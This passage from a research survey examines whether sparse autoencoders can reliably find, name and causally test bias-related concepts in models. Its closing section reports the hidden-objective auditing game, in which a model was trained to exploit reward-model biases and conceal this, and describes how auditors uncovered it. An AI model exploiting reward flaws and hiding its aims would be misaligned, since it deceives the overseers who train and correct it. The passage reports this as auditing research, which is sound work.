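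Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. If SAEs trained on real models miss concepts at a similar rate, a search for unknown biases could overlook most of them, and testing the concepts it did find would not reveal the omission.

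It is also uncertain whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses about bias than a language model does. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs to find which features of a job application sway a model's hiring decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues have already done this by having a language model propose features and testing them with paired edits. HypotheSAEs would draw its candidates from the hiring decisions, so it might find attributes that a language model wouldn't propose. It would also find attributes that only correlate with the real cause, so researchers would still need paired edits to tell them apart. Running both methods on the same applications would show which finds more biases that paired edits confirm.

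## Whether discovered concepts are stable and correctly named

Using an SAE's features to count or correct biases, and not only to suggest them, depends on the features being stable and correctly named. If retraining the SAE produces different concepts, a list from one run partly reflects the SAE rather than the model under study. If a feature is misnamed, auditors may attribute a bias to the wrong concept.

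### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, so two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the data and its order fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

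The two runs shared only 30% of their features when each SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. They shared 42% when each had 32,768 features and was trained on Pythia 160M. Chance can't explain these matches, because in Pythia's 768 dimensions a random direction's closest match among 32,768 others would have a similarity of only about 0.15. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

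Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name predicted its activity well. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These features look more stable than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder vectors.

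The unstable features also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. When the researchers removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result, removing unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they more often responded to fragments of words.

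Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly every run for the other 80. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run produced a different set. If an image generator represented skin tone in such a region, two SAEs might divide it at different points without either being wrong.

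### How much better training can help

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that SAEs can be much more consistent than these results suggest. They measure consistency with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,a'_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}.$$

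Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are directions from two dictionaries with $n$ features each, and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of these directions between the dictionaries. Two dictionaries with the same directions score 1.

Top-k SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M had an average similarity of 0.80, which does not mean that 80% of the features recurred. 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated the agreement between the names within those pairs at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so an auditor should not expect 0.80 from an SAE found online.

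The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found top-k SAEs more consistent than those trained with an L1 penalty, though many L1 features in their test were rarely active, which lowered the L1 average. Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the latter study, at a similar level of sparsity, 81% of the L1 features were stable, against 52% for top-k, but the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83%, against 89%). An auditor would do better to measure the stability of a particular SAE than to infer it from the type. Good reconstruction is no substitute for this test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

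Runs can disagree even when their features are correct. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 artificial ones, its dictionary matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the SAE had more features than it needed, each run could learn a different good match for the same true feature.

Rare features are the least consistent between runs. Those active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. A second run is therefore most likely to miss rare attributes, even when the search is meant to find them. This may be less of a problem for RAIGen because it trains on images from one prompt, so an attribute in 10% of its 5,000 images still provides 500 examples.

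### Dictionaries built from real data points

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict every dictionary entry to a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$D = WA.$$

The rows of $A$ are the activation vectors, the rows of $D$ are the dictionary entries, and each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If the data were the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), an entry could be (0.7, 0.3) but not (1, −1). This narrows the range of entries that each run can produce.

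Learning a weight for each of more than 100 million vectors would be impractical. The researchers therefore replace $A$ with a table $C$ of 32,000 cluster centres and allow small deviations $\Lambda$:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2 \le \delta.$$

On activations from the image encoder DINOv2, this relaxed version had an average similarity between runs of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a top-k SAE. The two explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% for the relaxed version and 89.5% for the top-k SAE).

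Part of this gain may come from the method's design rather than better concepts. Its dictionary is concentrated in far fewer directions than the top-k one, so a similar entry is easier to find in another run. The published pseudocode also initialises the dictionary with the cluster centres, so runs with the same centres start from the same dictionary.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the entries correspond to real concepts. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave each SAE exactly as many features as there were kinds of object. They tested how accurately the best single feature for each kind of object indicated whether that kind was in the picture. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the top-k SAE. These experiments used image encoders, not generators. A rare attribute might also lack its own cluster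 centre, and the restriction could then make it harder to represent.

### Different sizes give different concepts

Even a perfectly repeatable dictionary might be only one of several reasonable ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a list of concepts that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

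An SAE can be tested for completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into it. If its reconstruction improves, it was missing something. In a comparison of two SAEs on GPT-2, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction.

Larger SAEs tend to merge concepts. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but an SAE with nine can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each object then activates one feature instead of two, which the sparsity rule rewards. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital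 E. Given only the names of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

In a bias audit, one dictionary might contain "woman" and "doctor" while another contains "female doctor". Both could be useful, but they would rank rare attributes differently because a combination is rarer than its parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for the task at hand.

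### Feature splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, one SAE in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) had separate features for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. An auditor who notices the split can combine the features.

Absorption is harder to notice. A broad feature is inactive on some inputs because a narrower feature has taken over its role there. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating that feature showed that the model was getting the first letter from it.

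Training for sparsity encourages absorption. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for everything else about "short". Two separate features represent the word with strengths 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A merged feature with direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ needs a single strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. It gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty, and in a top-k SAE it frees one of the $k$ places. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss when one property always implies another. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones, and they name bias as an application at risk.

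An invented example shows how absorption could distort an audit. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 stories about hospital staff, and 500 of the main characters are women, including 200 nurses. The SAE has one feature for women and another for female nurses. Since every female nurse is a woman, the second feature can absorb the first, leaving the "woman" feature active in only the other 300 stories about women. The auditor would then report 30% women and a Fairness Discrepancy of 0.28, although the true split is even. Among the nurses, the auditor would find no women. Multiplying the "woman" feature's strength to correct the supposed bias would not affect the female nurses, because its strength in their stories is zero.

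### A theory in which the concepts are real

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model could have a fixed set of basic features even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. They assume that a model represents every input $x$ as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions and at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero. They prove that if the inputs combine the features in enough ways, a smaller dictionary can represent every input exactly only by using at least twice as many active features on some of them.

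Real SAEs are too small to contain every feature. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, concerns which ones they find. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and the features are numbered from most to least common, a well-trained SAE with $m$ entries and the right sparsity recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. In other words, a feature has to be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. Larger SAEs should therefore extend the same list, not replace it.

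Peng, Kleinberg and Garg derived three predictions and tested them on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE persist in all larger ones | About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature SAE had matches in all five larger SAEs |
| SAEs trained on different data share features | 26–59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal component analysis |
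| Large SAEs contain both broad and narrow features | Recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 features at every level of three hierarchies |

The third prediction implies that broad features lost through splitting should eventually return. An SAE with only one feature available for pets will learn something close to "pet". With two, it will learn "pet dog" and "pet cat", so no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". The researchers found this pattern for words starting with "a". In the smallest dictionary, one feature was active on 96% of the words starting with "ab". The best feature for "a" was active on only 24% of them in a dictionary of 2,048 features, but on 95% in the largest dictionary. The dip disappeared when smaller SAEs could use as many active features per input as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may be the main cause.

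This is the best reason so far to think that some discovered concepts belong to the model and not just to the SAE. However, the evidence comes from embedding models, not generative ones, and about 30% of the smaller SAE's directions did not persist. The principle also guarantees only common features, so it helps little with rare attributes.

Relaxing the sparsity reduces splitting but could make the dictionary less repeatable. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 80, the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12%.

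### Features that miss similar inputs

Looking only at the inputs that activate a feature can't reveal the inputs it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, had the model write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. The language model never received a name for the feature, so a poor name couldn't affect the result.

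In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had names that predicted their activity with a score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts meant to imitate the originals, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check the quality of the imitations, people compared 62 that had failed to activate the features with the originals. They rated 79% as indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts that had activated the features.

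Only about 6% of the well-scored features did this badly, but the test excluded the hardest cases: features that were active too rarely or needed a long context. These exclusions removed nearly four-fifths of the original sample. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This seems to conflict with the prediction that larger SAEs recover broad features better. Overly strict sparsity might explain part of the drop, since Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity in SAEs that allowed more active features.

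### How automatic names are scored

Once a language model has named a feature, a second model can test the name. In detection scoring, the second model reads the name and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it tries to identify the particular words that activate the feature (*Group-SAE*, 2024, describes both methods). In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), names scored better when they were based on examples from the whole range of a feature's activity instead of only its strongest activations. RAIGen names its features from the strongest images, so its names may be too narrow.

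A name can score well and still fit many passages that don't activate the feature, because the tests typically contain as many active passages as inactive ones. Paulo and Belrose used 100 of each. Suppose the second model, given a name, accepts 90% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones, so it is right 92.5% of the time. If the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary passages, then 10,000 passages include 100 active and 9,900 inactive ones. The second model would accept 90 of the active passages and 495 of the inactive ones, so only about 15% of the passages it accepts would activate the feature.

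Names can also score well when the model has learned nothing about language. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the features still had names with high scores, but few of the features reappeared with another seed.

Even an accurate score applies only to the kind of data in the test. If a "female doctor" feature really responds to long hair, its name will score well as long as nearly all the long-haired doctors in the test images are women. The name will fail on pictures of surgeons, whose caps cover their hair. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure in which an AI agent proposes a name, tests it with several scores and revises it. This can remove poor names, but each new kind of data still needs its own test.

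### What an auditor can check

The simplest check on stability is to train several SAEs with different seeds and compare their concepts. If a concept appears in half of all runs, the chance that five runs all miss it is only 3%. An auditor looking for hypotheses can keep every concept that appears, whereas one who plans to edit features should prefer those that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief additional training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Extra runs needn't take long, because the SAEs can share their training data. RAIGen spends most of its time generating images, so four more runs on the same images would add at most 68 minutes per prompt.

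Feature names need testing on data that played no part in choosing them, preferably from the setting where the auditor will use the feature. Ten examples are too few for a firm conclusion, because a feature that is active on 74% of inputs that fit its name would be active on all ten about one time in twenty.

The test should also include negative examples, inputs that lack the named concept. Random ones are usually too easy, so the auditor should choose inputs that resemble the concept in other ways. For "female doctor", these could include long-haired men in white coats and female patients. Female doctors in surgical caps would test whether the feature stays inactive when the concept is present. If the feature is active for the long-haired men and inactive for the women in caps, it needs a new name before it is used for counting or steering.

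## Whether a concept linked to a bias also causes it

A feature can be stable and correctly named and still not contribute to the bias it accompanies. Suppose an image generator represents "short hair" and "man" as two numbers that are equal in every picture of an engineer, but only the "man" number affects whether the engineer is a man. Each number predicts the engineer's gender perfectly, so recording the numbers and looking at the pictures can't show which one the generator uses. Setting each number to zero in turn would show this, because only the change to "man" would alter the share of men.

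Real concepts rarely match this closely, but many occur together. Researchers often find features by association, such as through correlations or probes, and then steer or ablate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such associations can predict the effects of these edits.

### Intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues define intervention attribution as the expected product of an edit and the gradient of the output:

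$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the model's activations on a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the edit makes to them, and $F(H)$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient $\nabla F$ lists how quickly the output changes with each activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. If a model has two activations, both equal to 2, and its output equals the second, the gradient is (0, 1). Ablating the first activation, which sets it to 0, is the edit (−2, 0) and has an attribution of 0, while ablating the second is the edit (0, −2) and has an attribution of −2.

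Observed associations between a concept and a biased output do not in general determine how much editing the concept would change the output. Running prompts shows the output only at the activations those prompts produce, and an edit can produce activations that none of them did. Suppose two prompts produce the activations $(x_1, x_2) = (0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, with outputs 0 and 1. The formulas $x_1$, $x_1 + 100x_2$ and $x_1 - 100x_2$ all fit both prompts, but under them raising $x_2$ by 1 would change the output by 0, 100 and −100 respectively. No statistic computed from the two prompts can determine which formula is right. More prompts help only if their activations vary in the direction of the edit.

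This problem arose in practice in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which those prompts varied. Someone who has the model's weights can instead compute the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

The gradient also helps to explain why a probe goes wrong. The probe here is a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's strength. If $\rho$ is the change it predicts for an edit, then

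$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The Stein residual $s$ reflects curvature, since the slope of a line fitted across prompts can differ from the slope of the model's response at each prompt. The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when the probe's estimate for a feature includes the effects of other activations that vary with it but that the edit doesn't change, as with short hair. The edit-gradient covariance $e$ arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. This can happen in ablation, which makes a larger change where the feature is stronger.

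Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The last column adds the actual average change, calculated from the formula for the output.

| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal numbers | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
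| Covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The covariance example shows a weakness of attribution. Ablation lowers the output by 1 when the activation is 2 and doesn't change it when the activation is 0, so the average change is −0.5. The probe happens to predict this correctly, but the attribution is twice as large because it assumes that the slope at the starting point stays the same all the way to zero. Integrated gradients, which DiffLens uses, would be exact here because they average the slope along the path.

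### How well gradients predict real edits

Guo and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using an existing SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The researchers ablated one feature at a time on prompts that had not been used to select it, and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the predictions of the gradient and the probe. Errors in the table are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

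| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign | Gradient: average error | Probe: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there. The scoring counts each of these predictions as a wrong sign, so a low score does not mean that the probe usually predicts the opposite of what happens. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens, which nearly eliminated the zero predictions. On the four models, these probes still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases. They therefore agree with the attribution more often, but do not reliably show whether an edit will raise or lower the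 output.

Probes also overestimate effects. Guo and colleagues picked the features with the largest probe coefficients and steered each by a small amount. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effects. In the same test, attribution estimates had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs and were almost exactly the right size.

For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An association-based method called FDFI had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating its top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating its 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the top-ranked feature was four times as large. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Since ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability, that feature had been lowering the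 probability of the correct answer. Someone who assumed from its association with the task that it supported the answer would have edited it in the wrong direction. This example is an illustration, not independent evidence, because it was chosen to be a case in which attribution had done better than FDFI.

In a better test of selection, which used all the tasks, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task by each method and ablated them together on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than ablating those chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient. On Gemma 2 9B, the average effect was 2.17 standard deviations for attribution and 0.03 for probe coefficients. Attribution also beat FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but its average advantage over FDFI could have been due to chance.

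These results hold best for small edits. When the researchers steered a feature by an amount equal to its maximum observed strength, attribution had the right sign in at least about 95% of cases. At five times that amount, the attribution estimate was off by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of the features FDFI selected. Corrections that strengthen a feature severalfold therefore need to be tested directly at the intended strength.

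None of the eleven tasks measured social bias. The output was the log-probability of a single answer, while a skew is a difference between the probabilities of several answers. The mathematics also applies to a skew, for example with $F$ defined as $\log P(\text{he}) - \log P(\text{she})$, but the accuracy figures might be different.

### Affecting an answer and causing a skew

Attribution includes the size of the edit, which a ranking by gradient alone leaves out. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues show how much this can matter in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped. They took some sets from a probe that distinguishes true from false statements.

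| Features ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's output, counting how active they are | 17.6% |
| High on both the probe-direction and gradient rankings | 12.1% |
| Directions closest to the probe's | 6.1% |
| Steepest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

A feature with a steep gradient may be inactive on most prompts, in which case ablating it changes nothing. This probably explains why the gradient ranking did poorly here although attribution did well for Guo and colleagues. The features high on both rankings also did not control honesty in general. They supported the answer "true", whether or not it was correct. In a test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "true" to "false", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

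Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared attribution with correlation on bias tasks. They asked Gemma 2 9B to assign a race, a gender or a level of education to 41 professions. They compared its answers with equal shares for race and gender, and with US labour statistics for education. They then ablated the 100 features per layer that ranked highest either by attribution, meaning their estimated effect on the model's answer, or by correlation with a demographic label.

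Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced the race skew by 34.2% and the gender skew by 6.1%. The model could still recognise the race or gender associated with a name nearly as well as before, or slightly better. But ablating features chosen by attribution increased the education skew by 75.5%, while ablating those chosen by correlation reduced it by about 31%. After the attribution-based ablation, the model assigned a bachelor's degree to many professions regardless of what they require.

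Removing the chosen features in the education test clearly changed the answers, so the features did have a causal effect. They seem to have helped the model distinguish between professions, so removing them made it fall back on a common answer. Shan and Mueller computed attribution for the probability of the model's answer, so features that support accurate answers can score highly, as well as those that support stereotyped ones. Computing attribution for the skew itself would be a more direct way to find the features that cause it.

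They also found that the top attribution features responded to formal language and technical terms, not to explicit mentions of demographic groups. Even if ablation shows that such a feature contributes to a race skew, an auditor cannot conclude that the feature represents race.

A direction can also change a model's decisions under strong steering without causing any skew in its original decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that Gemma 3 12B treated mortgage applicants with Black- and White-associated names equally, yet steering it with 5 to 40 times the average difference in activations between the two groups could reverse its decisions.

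### Predicting side effects before steering

A feature that contributes to a skew may still be a poor choice for editing if steering it disturbs other things. Checking every feature by steering it on many prompts is slow, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the disturbance in advance. The experiment covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

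Duan measured two properties. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens in context $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\overline{\Delta\ell}\big).$$

A value of 1 means the change is always in the same direction. Collateral spread is the average number of features in a later layer that change by more than a set threshold when the researcher steers the feature.

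The predictions used properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly its direction points towards particular output tokens. A regression fitted to some features ranked others that were not used in the fit. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured ranks.

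| Model | Stability | Collateral spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These correlations are high enough to help choose which features to test first, but too low to replace the test. When Duan steered new features on new text in GPT-2, those predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral spread, measured in later features per unit of effect. In Pythia they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama only on spread, which fell from 0.281 to 0.209. In Gemma, spread fell very slightly, from 0.450 to 0.433. The most useful predictor also varied between models, so an auditor would need to refit the regression for each one.

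Collateral spread counts changes inside the model, some of which may never matter to a user. It also does not measure bias, since a feature could be stable and disturb nothing else because it controls something harmless, such as a punctuation mark.

### BiasLens and the geometry of concepts

BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, scores a language model's bias without comparing its answers to test questions. The user names a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female". The calculation then has three steps:

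1. GPT-4o writes 150 sentences about each concept. At every layer, a simple classifier learns to distinguish their activations from those of random web text. The direction it learns is called a concept activation vector.
2. The model reads one neutral sentence. BiasLens pushes its activations along the concept's vector at every layer until the classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present. An SAE encodes the last layer's activations with and without the push, and BiasLens scales both lists of feature strengths to a standard size and subtracts one from the other. The difference, $C$, represents the concept.
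3. The bias score compares how close the target is to each reference:

$$\text{score} = \big|\cos(C_{\text{target}}, C_1) - \cos(C_{\text{target}}, C_2)\big|.$$

If "doctor" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with "male" and 0.40 with "female", the score is 0.10. The score would be the same if the two similarities were swapped, so it shows the size of the difference but not which gender "doctor" is closer to.

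Gao and colleagues checked the scores against four behavioural tests on restaurant and film reviews. The targets were six topics, such as food and service, and the references were positive and negative sentiment. The table gives the correlation between BiasLens's ranking of the topics and each test's ranking.

| Behavioural test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in overall classification performance (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
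| Gap in recognising positive reviews | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to changed sentiment words | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Gap in predicted sentiment | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

With six topics, a correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. That is close agreement, but a correlation of at least 0.71 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The results for Llama range from perfect agreement to almost complete reversal, partly because the behavioural tests give conflicting results. BiasLens scores also correlated fairly well (0.42 to 0.79) with an older measure of gender associations based on similarities between sentences. That measure also uses the model's internal geometry, so the agreement is weaker evidence about what the model does.

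Even perfect agreement between concept similarity and biased behaviour would not show that the similarity causes the behaviour. Associations in the training text could make "doctor" resemble "male" internally and separately make the model write about male doctors. BiasLens steers the model only to obtain a vector for each concept. It does not test whether reducing the similarity between "doctor" and "male" makes the model write about fewer male doctors. If the sentences generated by GPT-4o tend to use "he" for doctors, some of the similarity may also come from those sentences rather than from the model under study.

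In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between bias in word embeddings and bias in practical tasks that held reliably across tasks and languages, as recounted in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026). *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some later work on prompted language models found stronger links. But a correlation would not be enough for someone who wants to correct a model, because changing an internal bias score can leave behaviour unchanged, according to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026).

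BiasLens is better suited to suggesting what to test. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, it gave surgery a score of 0.113 for public versus private insurance, the highest of surgery's scores across five pairs of patient groups. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a link between surgery and insured patients, but patients in both groups have insurance, and the score doesn't show which group is more closely linked to surgery. An auditor could follow up by giving the model medical cases that differ only in the type of insurance.

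### Tests that would show that a feature drives a skew

An auditor could justify the claim that a feature drives a skew with the following sequence of tests:

1. Measure the skew in the model's ordinary outputs, against a stated reference.
2. Express the skew as a single number, such as the difference in log-probability between "he" and "she", and compute each feature's attribution for that number. The calculation should cover every token or image position that the edit will change.
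3. Ablate the chosen features on new prompts and measure the skew again.
4. Ablate control features that remove at least as much of the activation. Some should be associated with the skew but have low attribution. Tiwari and colleagues' comparison partly meets this standard: the features closest to the probe's direction removed 13.9% of the activation's size and those high on both rankings only 5.7%, yet the latter flipped twice as many answers.
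5. Check that the outputs still make sense and that other attributes have not become more skewed.
6. Repeat the test with an SAE trained from a different random seed, and test the feature's name separately.

Suppose 90% of the engineers a model generates are men and the reference is an equal split. If ablating the chosen features reduces the share to 70%, while ablating the controls leaves it at 89%, the chosen features account for about half of the 40-point gap. If the share stays at 90%, the chosen features may still matter, because other features may carry the same information. Ablating the likely substitutes together with the chosen features would help check this.

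## Whether looking inside finds biases that output tests miss

Ablation can show that a feature drives a skew researchers have already measured. To learn whether an internal audit also finds skews that output tests miss, researchers need a bias that they know about and the auditors don't. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an audit missed a bias or there was none to find. They usually train a model to have a particular bias, give it to auditors without telling them what the bias is, and score their guesses.

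Both kinds of audit also need equal effort. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, warn that an apparent success for an internal tool may really come from better prompting. They also prove a limit on what looking inside can add. Let $D$ be the prompts and answers the auditor already has, $V$ any explanation the model has given, and $W$ the output of the internal tool. The auditor must predict the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. Adding $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

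$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond everything else the auditor has. If $I$ is 0.01 (using natural logarithms), the gain is at most 7 percentage points. If the outputs already give the bias away, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first learned about 52 such biases from synthetic documents, for instance that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

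*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Looking for clues in active SAE features was one of several techniques the auditors used. The SAE's training data included the synthetic documents about the biases, an advantage that an outside auditor would normally lack.

Output methods could also expose the objective. When researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward-model biases. The rate rose to 11.4% when the model continued a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. At that rate, 20 samples have about a 91% chance of including at least one revealing passage. The game therefore shows that auditors can find a hidden objective when SAEs are among their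 tools, but not that they need SAEs.

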